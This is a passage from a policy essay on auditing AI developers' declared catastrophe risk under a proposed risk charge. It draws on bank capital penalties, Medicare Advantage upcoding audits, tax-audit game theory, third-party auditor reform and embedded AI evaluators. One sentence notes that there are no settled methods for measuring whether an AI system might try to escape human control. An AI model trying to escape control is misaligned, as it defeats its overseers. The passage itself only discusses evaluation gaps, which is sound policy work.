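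For the honest declaration, r = s, to be the cheapest one whatever the supported estimate is, the penalty must fall as declared risk rises, at the rate T′(r) = −H/r. This gives:

T(r) = H × ln(1/r) + a constant

If the assessed harm were $20 billion, a developer that had declared a 0.2% risk would owe about $32 billion more ($20 billion × ln 5) after a catastrophe than one that had declared 1%. In theory, this formula gives developers a financial incentive to declare honestly without any audits, but few could pay the penalty. Sizova's model likewise limits penalties to what a bank can afford.

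The Basel Committee has since revised its rules in the Basel III reforms. Sizova objects that the revision halves the penalties, while the committee expected it to raise market risk's share of banks' capital requirements by 22%. Banks would then gain more by understating their risk and face smaller penalties for it. However, the revision also halves the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty is still a third of the basic requirement.

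Basel III also bases capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, so larger extreme losses now raise the requirement. Supervisors still use value-at-risk for backtesting, partly because it is easier to check. Countries have adopted the new rules on different timetables.

### Health insurers gain by declaring more risk

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, pays insurers a monthly amount for each member and pays more for members with more serious diagnoses. Without this adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. But the adjustment also gives insurers a reason to report as many diagnoses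 as they can.

*Medicare Advantage in the Hot Seat*, from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisory body that these insurers will be overpaid by about 14%, or $76 billion, in 2026. Excess diagnoses explain only part of that, since insurers also attract people who cost less than their diagnoses predict. Audits of individual plans give more direct evidence of exaggerated diagnoses. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that two plans frequently exaggerated their members' health needs and received almost $180 million too much over two years.

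Banks short of capital report too little risk and health insurers report too much, so in both industries the errors favour the firm. An AI authority should likewise expect developers to understate their risk under a risk charge, even if some overstate it today.

Overstated diagnoses are easier to audit than understated AI risk. CMS can ask an insurer for the medical record behind each diagnosis and reject any diagnosis that lacks one. An auditor checking for understated AI risk has to find evidence that the developer left out, and has no list of claims to work through.

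### From a sample to a whole contract

CMS checks diagnoses by choosing a sample of an insurer's members and asking for their medical records. It can then recover the overpayments for only those members, or extrapolate by applying the sample's error rate to everyone covered by the contract.

Suppose a contract covers 100,000 people, and an audit of 200 finds an average overpayment of $300. The insurer repays $60,000 if only the sampled overpayments are recovered, or $30 million if the finding is extrapolated to the whole contract. Recovering only the sampled overpayments gives a penalty multiple of 0.002, which would hardly deter anyone even if an audit were certain. Extrapolation raises the multiple to 1, which is enough only if every overpayment is certain to be detected. Insurers that knowingly submit false claims can also be sued for fraud and face triple damages, but the government must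 prove they acted knowingly.

An AI authority could extrapolate from a sample of one developer's records to the rest of them. If auditors rescored 200 of 10,000 test transcripts and found that the developer had missed a tenth of the dangerous answers, they could apply that rate to the other 9,800. They could not scale up the developer's declared probability as easily, because one hidden result may matter more than thousands of routine ones.

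### Fifteen years of dispute

CMS first proposed extrapolation in 2010. By the autumn of 2025 it had never used the method to set an overpayment, according to *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* by WilmerHale, a law firm that represents insurers in these disputes.

The main dispute was whether the audits held insurers to an unfair standard. CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis using claims from traditional Medicare, where it pays doctors and hospitals directly and mostly doesn't audit the diagnoses. Suppose 10% of the people recorded as having a disease don't have it. If those who do have it cost an extra $3,333 each, the average extra cost across everyone with the diagnosis is $3,000, and CMS pays insurers that amount. An insurer that can count only diagnoses supported by medical records will then receive an extra $3,000 for patients who cost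 an extra $3,333.

In 2012 CMS agreed to subtract an allowance for this, called the fee-for-service adjuster. In 2018 it proposed to drop the allowance, based on its own study. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology* reports that the study found individual claims could be wrong 40% of the time or more, but the median error rate for whether a patient had a given condition was only 2%. Insurers obtained the data and criticised the study, which CMS then abandoned.

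CMS dropped the adjuster anyway in its 2023 final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage*. The agency said it would extrapolate audit results from payment year 2018 onwards but not for 2011–2017. It now argued that the law did not require the adjuster in audits.

Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued. On September 25, 2025, a federal court in Texas vacated the rule because CMS had replaced its original reasons with new ones without giving the public fair notice. The court did not decide whether CMS could drop the adjuster for better-explained reasons or apply a new method to past years. The government appealed and made its arguments in the *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026).

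CMS proposed further changes to the audits on November 16, 2026. It expects them to recover about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027. The proposal is part of a wider package against healthcare fraud that CMS says will save $90 billion over ten years, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026).

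Investors seem to have taken the threat seriously. Two days after the proposal, Humana's shares fell 13% and UnitedHealth's 10%, according to a promotional news release quoted in EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026). Other news could have contributed to the fall, but repayments for the sampled members alone would hardly have worried shareholders of such large companies.

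An AI authority can learn as much from the delay as from the overpayments, because late repayments deter less. A legislature could prevent much of the delay by setting the extrapolation method, the years it covers and any allowances in law before the first declarations arrive. Developers would still sue, but they could not complain that the authority had changed the rules without notice.

The authority should also set the charge using the same standard of evidence that it uses in audits. Suppose it chose a rate to raise $1 billion a year, based on unaudited declarations that understated the industry's risk by half. Once audits corrected the declarations, the same rate would raise $2 billion, and honest developers could fairly say that the authority had never meant to charge them so much. If the charge is based on assessed harm, the authority can avoid this problem by setting the rate according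 to that harm rather than a revenue target.

CMS has also tried to remove the incentive for some overstatement. Insurers search members' medical charts for extra diagnoses, including some with no link to any treatment. Healthcare Dive reported a proposal to stop counting these unlinked diagnoses, which CMS's actuaries expected to save more than $7 billion in 2027. An AI authority could similarly refuse to lower a developer's charge for a safeguard that nobody had tested under the prescribed conditions. The developer could still describe the safeguard in its declaration, but exaggerating how well it worked wouldn't reduce the charge.

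## Choose what to audit and who does it

The deterrence condition uses the same audit probability for every developer. In practice, an authority reads the declarations before deciding whom to audit, so it can base that decision on what they contain. It must also choose the auditors, who may have their own reasons to report no problems.

### Random audits and cut-off rules

Purely random audits waste effort on developers with little to hide. Suppose six of the twelve developers have evidence for a risk of 1% and six for 0.2%, the penalty multiple is 2, and audits always succeed. Random audits must cover half of all developers, or six a year, to meet the deterrence condition. But a developer that declares 1% has not understated its risk, so the authority can audit half of those that declare 0.2% and deter understatement just as well with three audits a year.

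Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, studied a cut-off rule under which the tax office audits everyone who reports less than a set income and nobody who reports more. They found that this rule never does worse than random audits. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, it is the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

Suppose an AI authority sets the cut-off at 0.5%. The developer in the running example would certainly be audited if it declared 0.2%, so it declares 0.5%, pays $100 million instead of $200 million and avoids an audit. A developer whose evidence supports 0.3% has to tell the truth. *The Tax Compliance* (1986), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, points out the odd result that the only people audited are those with no incentive to lie. The audits bring in no extra money, but the tax office must carry them out to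 keep everyone else from reporting less.

Another drawback of using the rule for a risk charge is that every developer with a risk above 0.5% would declare exactly 0.5%, so the authority could not tell a risk of 0.6% from one of 5%. It could raise the cut-off until no developer was above it, but then it would be auditing everyone.

Kim Border and Joel Sobel found a more efficient scheme, in which the chance of an audit falls gradually as reported income rises and some taxpayers get a rebate when an audit shows they were honest. Border doubted that rebates would become law. He thought it might be unfair to reward only the honest people who happened to be audited, and that lawmakers would not pay citizens for doing their duty. The fairness objection would not apply if the authority audited every AI developer each year. A rebate of 2% of the charge, worth $4 million to an honest developer in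 the running example, might make companies less reluctant to open their files.

### Comparing developers with one another

An authority can also compare each developer's declaration with those of similar firms. It might predict each developer's risk from its models' test scores and number of users, then audit the three developers whose declared risk falls furthest below the prediction. Each developer would have a reason to avoid being among those with the largest gaps. The comparison requires evidence gathered in the same way at each company. The joint assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a precedent, since one evaluator examined four developers within the same month.

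Competition for a fixed number of audits can also work against the authority. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, describe a congestion effect, in which each suspicious return makes an audit of the others less likely. Suppose the evidence supports 1% at all twelve developers, the authority can afford three audits, and the penalty multiple is 3. If only one developer declares 0.2%, it is certain to be audited and can expect to lose by lying. If all twelve declare 0.2%, each has a 25% chance of an audit. Multiplied by 3, that gives 0.75, which is below 1, so each can expect to gain by lying. Either everyone being honest or everyone lying can therefore persist. In the model, when the tax office also chooses its audits strategically but can't afford all the audits it wants, the usual result is that nobody complies.

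If auditors choose targets by comparing developers' reports, twelve companies that watch each other closely could all drift into understating their risk without agreeing to do so. Comparisons also miss errors that the whole industry shares, and they direct auditors towards a developer that really is safer than its rivals. They are more useful for choosing which developers to examine more closely than for deciding which ones don't need an audit.

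### The temptation to skip an audit

Suppose an authority announces twelve audits, and the threat makes every developer honest. Once the declarations arrive, the authority knows that each audit will cost $5 million and find nothing, so it can save $60 million by cancelling them all. Developers can foresee this, so the threat no longer deters them. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, call such announcements "empty threats" and model a tax office that decides whom to audit only after reading the returns.

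Their model has a simple version for a risk charge. Some developers have evidence for 1% and the others for 0.2%, so a declaration of 0.2% may be true or false. Let q be the share of developers with the higher risk, c the cost of an audit and R the total payment an audit recovers from a liar. The authority gains by auditing a low declaration if the chance that it is false is greater than c/R. By the deterrence condition, a developer gains by lying if the chance of an audit is less than 1 divided by the penalty multiple. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour when:

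share of high-risk developers that lie = (1 − q) × c / (q × (R − c))

This share cannot be zero unless audits are free. If nobody lied, the authority would stop auditing, and lying would become profitable again. But the share can be small. With a penalty multiple of 3, an audit recovers $480 million from a developer that declared a risk of 0.2% instead of 1%. If half of the developers have the higher risk and an audit costs $5 million, about 1% of those higher-risk developers lie, and the authority audits a third of the low declarations.

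That result depends on the authority valuing each dollar it recovers as much as each dollar it spends. But penalties usually go to the treasury, while the authority pays for audits from its own budget. If its officials weighted recovered money at only a twentieth of their own costs, R would effectively be $24 million, and 26% of the high-risk developers would lie.

Graetz and colleagues also allow for habitual compliers, who report honestly whatever their incentives. A larger share of habitual compliers does not reduce the total number of lies, as long as some audits are still worth their cost. Reports of low income become more trustworthy, so the remaining strategic taxpayers can lie more often before an audit is worth its cost. A few scrupulous AI developers could similarly make reports of low risk more credible, which would let the rest understate their risks more often.

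An authority rewarded for honest declarations, rather than for the penalties it collects, would be especially tempted to skip audits, because developers have already filed their declarations when it decides whether to audit. The legislature can remove that choice by requiring a yearly audit of every large developer and setting aside money that the authority can spend only on audits. Illinois requires audits in its AI law, and companies that signed the White House accord have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

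### Let chance choose the records

If the authority examines all twelve developers every year, it no longer needs a rule for choosing among them. But no auditor can read everything inside an AI company, so auditors should choose partly at random which models, test results and internal records to open.

A declaration of 0.2% might rest on 50 supporting claims, for example that a model failed a certain test or that a safeguard blocked a certain share of attacks. Suppose three of them are false and the auditors draw ten at random. They miss all three only if each false claim is among the 40 they leave unopened:

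chance of missing all three = (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.504

The auditors therefore have about a 50% chance of opening at least one false claim.

| Claims opened, out of 50 | 1 is false | 3 are false | 5 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 69% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% | 93% |
| 30 | 60% | 94% | 99% |

Auditors may check a false claim and still think it is true. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising each false claim they check, their chance of catching at least one of the three in a draw of ten falls from 50% to 27%. The minimum penalty multiple then rises from 2 to 3.7, before allowing for cases that the authority cannot prove. If the auditors find one false claim, they should also have to check the 40 claims they did not draw, so that they can prove the whole understatement.

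A developer would do best to put its whole understatement into one decisive claim, because a random draw of ten of the 50 claims would miss it 80% of the time. Auditors could instead always open the five claims that affect the charge most and draw another five at random from the remaining 45. They would then be sure to open any false claim among the top five. Their chance of opening at least one of three false claims among the other 45 would fall to 30%, but those claims would affect the charge less.

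The draw should happen after the developer files, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen records in advance. The authority could base the draw on a public random number, such as a state lottery result, and publish how many records it must open. Neither side could then steer the selection, and officials would find it harder to skip a difficult item.

A list of claims contains only what the developer chose to include. To find omissions, auditors also need to sample from sources the developer did not prepare for them. They might pick 10 days at random from the logs of its computing clusters and trace every evaluation that ran on those days, or interview 20 randomly chosen employees without a manager present.

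### Who hires and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to choose and pay an outside firm to audit them each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

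Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a standard, and the factories they audited reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than a probability, because a second engineer can return to the same chimney. But a second auditor can rescore a test transcript or look for a missing log, so back-checks should work for the facts behind a declared risk. If auditors check ten claims at each developer, a second team could recheck two of them, chosen at random, without telling the first team which ones.

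Payment for AI evaluation still resembles the old system in Gujarat. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that evaluators have no settled system of funding and no standards for access or reporting. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and an evaluator might hesitate to offend a partner investing that much.

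Acquisitions, like fees, can threaten an auditor's independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its evaluators, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An authority that assigned and paid auditors would still need to stop them from selling themselves to a developer soon after auditing it.

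Assigning auditors at random will be harder for AI than in Gujarat because few organisations can do the work. The authority could divide each audit by subject, such as biological risks and cyberattacks, and draw a qualified team at random for each. It would also need to train new auditors, or the same few teams would return to the same developers every year or two.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

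Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest plan for such a profession in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want private auditors, commercial and non-profit, to verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how managers make safety decisions. An audit would lapse when its main assumptions no longer held, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt another review.

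Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can give. The first matches current best practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the second level, which gives auditors deeper access, as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. A risk charge gives developers a reason to deceive, so for now the penalty multiple must account for understatements that audits miss.

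Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors that would address some of the problems seen in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but they do not require central payment.

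Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not yet make standardised risk claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A charge would at least force developers to make claims in a standard form. Auditors could then check the facts and method behind each claim, but they could not certify that a declared risk of 0.2% was correct.

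### Reward auditors when they find nothing

Paying auditors a bounty for each false declaration can drive out good auditors, even though it looks like an efficient way to make auditors work hard. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how this can happen in a model where auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies observe this choice before deciding how safely to behave. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. If companies behave well whenever they face a good auditor, that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. It can't recover its investment, so good auditors disappear and companies stop behaving safely.

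Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors for every audit unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose good methods cost an extra $1 million per audit and the reward is $3 million. A developer that faces a good auditor declares honestly, so the auditor keeps $2 million. A careless auditor saves the $1 million, but the developer lies. If back-checks expose the failure half the time, the careless auditor expects to earn $1.5 million. If they expose it 20% of the time, the careless auditor expects $2.4 million, and the reward would have to exceed $5 million for good methods to earn the auditor more.

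Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme therefore depends on the government's ability to discover what auditors missed. They also warn that rewarding auditors can slow companies down unnecessarily when the risks are low. Their results come from a theoretical model, mostly with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The benefits weakened when they reduced the number of companies to about ten, so an authority that oversees twelve developers should probably rely on back-checks and the threat of losing accreditation as well as on pay.

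### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have recently let outside evaluators work on their premises. One of them, Anthropic, gave a team from METR what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access" in October 2026. The six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

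In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) set out narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

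| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

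Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

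METR's first results from Anthropic show the value of seeing private documents. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report also gave a central estimate just below 2 but described a speed-up of more than 2 as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

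The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Apollo Research and Transluce negotiated similar rights at OpenAI.

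Redactions weaken a risk charge less if they apply only to the published version of an audit report. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the authority should receive an auditor's full report directly, on the day it is finished. A developer could then ask to keep trade secrets out of the public version, or for time to fix a security flaw before publication, without delaying a penalty. The developer should not be able to exclude internal models or choose which employees the auditors meet, because it could use either power to hide an understatement of risk.

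### Employees who report an understatement

Auditors can examine only a sample of records, but the employees who worked on a declaration may already know it is false. Suppose audits alone have a 20% chance of detecting and proving an understatement, so the penalty multiple must be 5. If five employees know about the understatement and each has an independent 5% chance of providing proof, the detection probability rises to 38% and the multiple can fall to 2.6. With 20 such employees, the probability is 71% and the multiple can fall to 1.4. A dishonest developer would respond by telling fewer people, although this is difficult when a declaration draws on the work of many teams.

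Under US tax law, a whistleblower whose information leads the IRS to collect money is generally entitled to 15–30% of it if more than $2 million is in dispute. In 2012 the IRS paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had revealed how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. In the running example, a developer facing a penalty multiple of 3 would pay $480 million. An award of 15–30% would be $72–144 million, which could compensate an employee for losing a career in a small industry.

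Large awards could tempt an employee to let an understatement grow for several years to claim a share of a larger penalty, or to report an honest disagreement over forecasts as fraud. The authority could cap awards, reduce them for people who waited, and pay only when it had proved negligence or fraud. Tax whistleblowers can wait years for an award because the IRS must first collect the money from the taxpayer, who can appeal. A smaller payment once the authority had confirmed the facts would help someone who had lost their job.

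Employees may also fear dismissal for talking to an outside evaluator. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

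The public evidence does not show which account is right. Under either account, employees had reason to be unsure what they could tell an evaluator. OpenAI's terms for its new assessors, announced the following month, leave some of that uncertainty. NPR reported that if an employee contacts Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

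Under a risk charge, the law should let any employee give the authority or its assigned auditors evidence about a declaration without the developer's knowledge, even if their contract requires confidentiality. Developers could still punish staff who sent the same evidence to a journalist or a competitor. A developer that dismissed someone soon after they gave evidence to the authority or its auditors should have to prove that it had another reason.

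## Recompute past charges and claw back gains

Several years after a developer pays a charge, an audit may show that it was too low. The authority can then seek three kinds of payment, and the law should give each its own rules. A true-up collects the missing charge with interest, whether or not anyone was at fault. A penalty punishes misreporting, so the authority must first prove carelessness or intent. A clawback recovers what people gained from the understatement, such as bonuses, dividends, safety credits or profits from selling permits.

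### Why a true-up alone cannot deter

In the running example, the developer avoids $160 million by declaring a risk of 0.2% instead of 1%. If the law provides only for a true-up and the chance of detection is 20%, the developer expects to repay $32 million and keep $128 million. A true-up collects only what the developer already owed, so the penalty multiple is 1 and the deterrence condition holds only if the authority catches every understatement. Interest at the developer's own borrowing rate removes the benefit of paying late but adds no punishment.

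A true-up is still useful because it can cover errors that a penalty cannot. Penalties depend on the supported estimate, which a developer can keep low by skipping a worrying test. A true-up can count evidence that the developer didn't have when it filed but could reasonably have obtained, so skipping the test no longer keeps the charge low. Developers may also contest a true-up less than a penalty, since paying a true-up is not an admission of lying.

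### Insurers correct payrolls every year

Most American employers go through a true-up whenever they buy workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work. *Forecasting Audit Premiums*, a paper for actuaries, describes the process. The employer first pays a premium based on its expected payroll. After the policy ends, the insurer checks the actual payroll and the kinds of work people did, applies the agreed rates, and bills or refunds the difference. The standard clause, reproduced in Insurance Journal (2015), lets the insurer audit the employer's records for up to three years after the policy ends.

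From 2006 to 2018, final premiums were about 5% higher than the estimates in nearly every quarter, as one would expect when most businesses are growing. During the 2007–2009 recession, final premiums fell to about 3% below the estimates, so insurers owed more in refunds than they could collect in additional premiums.

The insurer adjusts the premium for actual payroll, not for accidents, so a builder with no injuries still owes more if it hired more people than it expected. An AI authority could treat measurable causes of risk in the same way. Suppose the prescribed method makes risk proportional to the number of users, and a developer declares 1% because it expects 500 million of them. If it ends the year with 600 million, the risk becomes 1.2% and the developer owes another $40 million, regardless of what it believed when it filed.

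When an employer doesn't respond to the audit, insurers in many states can add a charge, often 200% of the annual premium, and refund it if the employer cooperates. An AI authority should not base such a charge on the declared risk. The developer paid $40 million, so a 200% charge would be $80 million, and the developer would rather refuse the audit than hand over records that would cost it $160 million.

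Florida law goes further by requiring an employer that understates or conceals its payroll to pay its insurer a penalty of ten times the premium it avoided (Florida Senate, *Application for coverage; reporting payroll; payroll audit procedures; penalties*, 2023). In the running example, the penalty would be $1.6 billion. Because the insurer receives this money, it has a strong reason to look for hidden payroll.

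Collecting the money can be difficult even after a routine audit. *Forecasting Audit Premiums* warns that employers who have changed insurers have less reason to pay, and that those facing large bills may try to negotiate. An AI developer that has stopped selling models might also have less reason to pay.

### Estimates that tax offices check later

A declared probability is harder to correct than a declared payroll because no record later shows the right figure. The closest tax precedent concerns patents and similar property. Suppose a drug company sells a half-developed medicine to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country. Tax law requires the arm's-length price, the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. The company saves tax by charging less, and the tax office knows far less than the company about the medicine's prospects.

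Guidelines from the OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, call this property a hard-to-value intangible if there are no reliable comparisons and the forecasts behind the price are highly uncertain. If the medicine later earns far more than the company forecast, the tax office can treat the result as presumptive evidence that the price was too low. The company can avoid an adjustment in any of four ways:

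- It produces its original forecasts, including how it weighed the risks, and shows that the gap came from events it could not have foreseen. Alternatively, it shows that a foreseeable possibility came true and that it had not seriously misjudged the probability.
- The two countries had already agreed on the pricing method.
- The gap between forecast and result changes the price by no more than 20%.
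- Five years have passed since the year of the first outside sales, and results over that period were within 20% of the forecasts.

*INTM440176*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, lists the same exemptions. In the OECD's example, a company forecasts sales of at most 100 a year but sells 1,000 because of a natural disaster. Its original price stands unless other evidence shows it was wrong.

The OECD's *Guidance for Tax Administrations on the Application of the Approach to Hard-to-Value Intangibles* (2018) warns tax offices not to simply replace the forecast with the actual result. In one of its examples, a company sells a drug patent for 700 and expects sales of the drug to begin in the sixth year. They begin in the third, and the company can't show that it had allowed for this or that it was unforeseeable. The tax office works out what the price would have been if the company had given early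 sales a suitable probability. If that price is 1,000, the tax office adds 300 to the company's profits, but if it is 800, the office adds nothing because the difference is within 20% of the original price.

The approach does not extend national time limits for reopening tax returns. The OECD leaves countries free to lengthen them, or to make companies report such sales promptly.

Penelle, in *The OECD hard-to-value intangible guidance*, explains why even this use of later results is controversial. A bet that wins or loses $1 million on a fair coin toss is worth zero on average, but no single toss pays zero. A forecast is also an average over many possible outcomes, so a gap between the forecast and the actual outcome is not suspicious in itself. The same is true of a declared probability.

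### The stricter American rule

The OECD took its approach from American rules on periodic adjustments, which let the IRS revise the yearly payment for an intangible to match the income it produces. Under the federal regulation (eCFR), a company is generally exempt from adjustment if its total profits so far are between 80% and 120% of its forecast and it meets other conditions, such as having a written agreement. The regulation also makes an exception for extraordinary events beyond the company's control. A company that meets the conditions for five years in a row is exempt from later adjustments.

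The regulation gives the example of a migraine drug with forecast profits of 1,400 over five years. If the drug earns 1,450, the IRS makes no adjustment, even though profits in the fourth year are 200 instead of the expected 350. If it earns 2,850, the IRS can use all five years' profits as evidence, but it changes only the fifth year's payment. It can make that change even when the year of the original transfer is too old to reopen.

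Blessing (2025) concluded in *Periodic Adjustments and the Arm's Length Standard*, a memo for the IRS's chief counsel, that actual profits are decisive unless a listed exception applies, and that a company cannot rebut them by showing that its price was reasonable at the time. IRS advice from 2007 had treated actual profits as evidence that companies could rebut. Blessing also wrote that only the IRS can rely on actual profits, so a company cannot use disappointing results to defend a low price.

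Tax lawyers objected. Caplin & Drysdale's *All In* argues that Congress never meant to let the IRS ignore arm's-length prices or the normal time limit. An IRS official defended the memo in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Official Defends Periodic Adjustment Transfer Pricing Memo* (2025).

Blessing's best argument is that companies know much more than the IRS, which can seldom find out what they were thinking when they set a price. AI developers have the same advantage over an authority. But anyone can compare total profits with the forecast, whereas later evidence never reveals the true probability of a catastrophe. A rebuttable presumption therefore suits AI risk better.

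In the memo, Blessing would not let a company call revenue unforeseeable if it had told investors the revenue was possible but left it out of the forecast. Similarly, a developer that had discussed a danger with its board should not be able to call it unforeseeable later.

### Separate hindsight from what was knowable

Suppose nobody knows on filing day whether a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A careful assessor would put the chance at 25%. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 3.1% if the model can do it and 0.3% if it can't. The correct estimate is the weighted average:

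0.25 × 3.1% + 0.75 × 0.3% = 1%

Two years later, a test shows that the model could do it all along. With hindsight, the charge should have been $620 million, but an honest developer would have paid $200 million. The table shows that developer's total payment under three possible rules, assuming the truth is always discovered.

| Rule | Model has the ability (25% chance) | Model lacks it (75% chance) | Average charge |
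|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for what was knowable | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Use hindsight, with refunds | $620 million | $60 million | $200 million |
| Use hindsight, without refunds | $620 million | $200 million | $305 million |

Recomputing past charges with hindsight but without refunding overpayments overcharges honest developers by about half. Penelle reports a similar complaint from taxpayers, who argue that if the government can revise a price upwards with hindsight, they should be able to revise it downwards.

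Using hindsight with refunds is more attractive because it charges the right amount on average and the authority never has to decide what the developer could have known. However, it works only if the truth comes out as often when it is bad for the developer as when it is good. A developer would gladly pay for research that might earn it a $140 million refund, but would avoid research that might cost it $420 million. The authority should therefore charge for what the developer could have known, although that is harder to establish.

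This is easier for old models than for old patents because auditors can test the models again. The authority should require each developer to keep a working copy of every declared model and its safeguards throughout the look-back period. Auditors could then repeat the prescribed tests with the tools that existed on filing day. If those tools reveal the dangerous ability, the developer could have found it. If only newer tools reveal it, the discovery is mostly hindsight, though testers know that their methods improve. An estimate that made no allowance for better tests was too low even when the developer filed it.

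The rules should also list which kinds of later evidence can change a past charge.

| Later evidence | Effect on the past charge |
|---|---|
| Corrected user numbers, test scores or incident counts | Recalculate it |
| A dangerous ability found in the same model | Presume it was too low, and let the developer rebut |
| A failure of a safeguard that the declaration relied on | Presume it was too low, and let the developer rebut |
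| A catastrophe | Open an audit, but presume nothing from the event alone |
| A year without a catastrophe | None |
| A better method for estimating risk | None, but use the method in future |

### Tolerance, refunds and time limits

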